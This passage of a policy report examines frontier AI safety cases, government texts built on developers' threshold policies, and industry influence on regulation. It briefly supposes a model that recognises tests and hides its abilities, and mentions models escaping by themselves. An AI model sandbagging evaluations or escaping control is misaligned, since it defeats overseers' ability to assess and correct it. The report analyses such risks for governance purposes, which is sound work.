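OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that the surrounding controls would stop it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Safety cases shift the burden of proof, because a company must stop unless it can show that continuing is safe, whereas a threshold policy lets it continue unless a test finds something dangerous. This matters if a model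 can recognise a test and hide its abilities, because a low score would then satisfy the threshold policy but not a sceptical reader of the safety case.

Safety cases for frontier AI training are still partly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

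### Which government texts describe an older policy?

Governments that wrote developers' ideas into their own documents did not change them when the companies did.

| Text | What it took from developers | How it stands after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| British guidance, October 2023 | Thresholds, and no further steps without safeguards | Still has the condition that Anthropic has since loosened |
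| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds, and no development or deployment above them | Stricter on halting than Anthropic's current policy |
| EU code and California's law, 2025 | A duty to have a policy that includes thresholds | Companies can update the policy, but the duty still assumes thresholds |
| Australia's plan, November 2026 | Perhaps the duty to disclose a safety framework | Officials can still take the changes into account when they draft the bill |

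The British guidance has become less faithful to Anthropic's policy because the policy has changed and the guidance has not. The guidance is probably better on the pause as a result, but it is worse on models that escape by themselves.

The 18-point fidelity scale also becomes outdated. A law that required a convincing safety case before any further training but mentioned no thresholds would lose points for omitting them, even though it might restrict companies more than any text scored so far.

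### How could a government keep up?

Periodic review is the simplest remedy, but it is slow. If a ministry revises its guidance every two years, the text will be a year old on average. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks after the first. Most were probably minor, but at that pace a company would produce about a dozen versions in the thirteen months South Korea allowed between passing its AI law and bringing it into force. The delay does let officials decide whether a change is worth following. A rule that tracked Anthropic's policy automatically would have lost the unconditional pause in February.

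A technical body could move faster than a legislature. Britain's AI Security Institute published new advice on development in October 2026 without waiting for Parliament, and South Korea's ministry can amend the notice that explains how to count computing power. Delegation works well for test methods, which change often and need specialists, but less well for deciding how much risk the public should bear, because technical bodies answer to voters only indirectly and usually cannot order a company to stop.

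California requires companies to publish and follow their own policies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The rule stays up to date without any work by officials, but SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to test every three months and misses a date by a week has plainly broken its policy, but one that promises to test "as appropriate" and does so once a year probably has not.

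Companies may also keep separate documents for the regulator and for themselves. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. A regulator that enforced only the Frontier Governance Framework could not require those extra practices, and OpenAI could drop them without breaking any published legal commitment.

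These remedies work better together. A legislature could fix a minimum that companies cannot revise away, including a duty to stop when safeguards are not ready. A technical body could set and update the tests, and companies could publish the details. Companies should also have to explain any change that weakens a promise. SaferAI's researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't explain the change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for several of its versions, so this must take little effort. The EU code comes closest to this combination because it sets criteria that each company's own framework has to meet.

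### Do the companies end up writing their own rules?

Coggins and colleagues point out that AI developers both create the risks and shape how governments respond to them. Large American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to do policy-relevant research and comment on proposed rules. Developers helped shape the Seoul commitments before signing them. They also cite one another. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, justifies some of its principles by citing Meta's and Anthropic's. An official who compares several companies' policies may therefore think the companies reached an idea independently when they took it from one another. Coggins and colleagues suggest that the industry may have been regulating itself partly to avoid outside regulation.

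OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules in the United States based on what models can do. It has endorsed four Californian bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. It also intends to develop industry standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. OpenAI would not do this if it wanted no regulation, but it might if it wanted regulation in a familiar form.

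Governments can reply that they added duties the companies had not offered. Britain asked for notice when a model meets a threshold, California attached fines, South Korea has drafted a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Australia plans a regulator. This is a good answer to the charge that officials merely copied what industry gave them, but a weaker one on the central question, because nearly all of these additions concern reporting and enforcement. In Britain, California and the EU, companies still choose most of the thresholds at which a model counts as too dangerous.

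Industry can also influence policy through the subjects it leaves out. A government that starts from OpenAI's policy gets a short list of catastrophic risks and has to think of fraud or discrimination itself. China, which listed 31 risks, and India, which was concerned with testing in more languages, had borrowed little from the developers.

The record on halting development does not settle whether companies dictated the rules. Several companies had promised to stop building a model if its safeguards were not ready, but of the eight governments compared earlier, only Britain asked them to. If companies had simply dictated the rules, one might expect their own promise to appear in more of them. But a company might make a promise while hoping to avoid a law, because it can revise only the promise, as Anthropic did.

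Mengesha's registry partly guards against industry influence by having an independent technical panel with rotating members choose the scenarios and auditing standards. OpenAI has adopted something similar on a smaller scale. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards from inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. One of the four is METR, and officials who take its advice could reasonably ask for the same disclosures.
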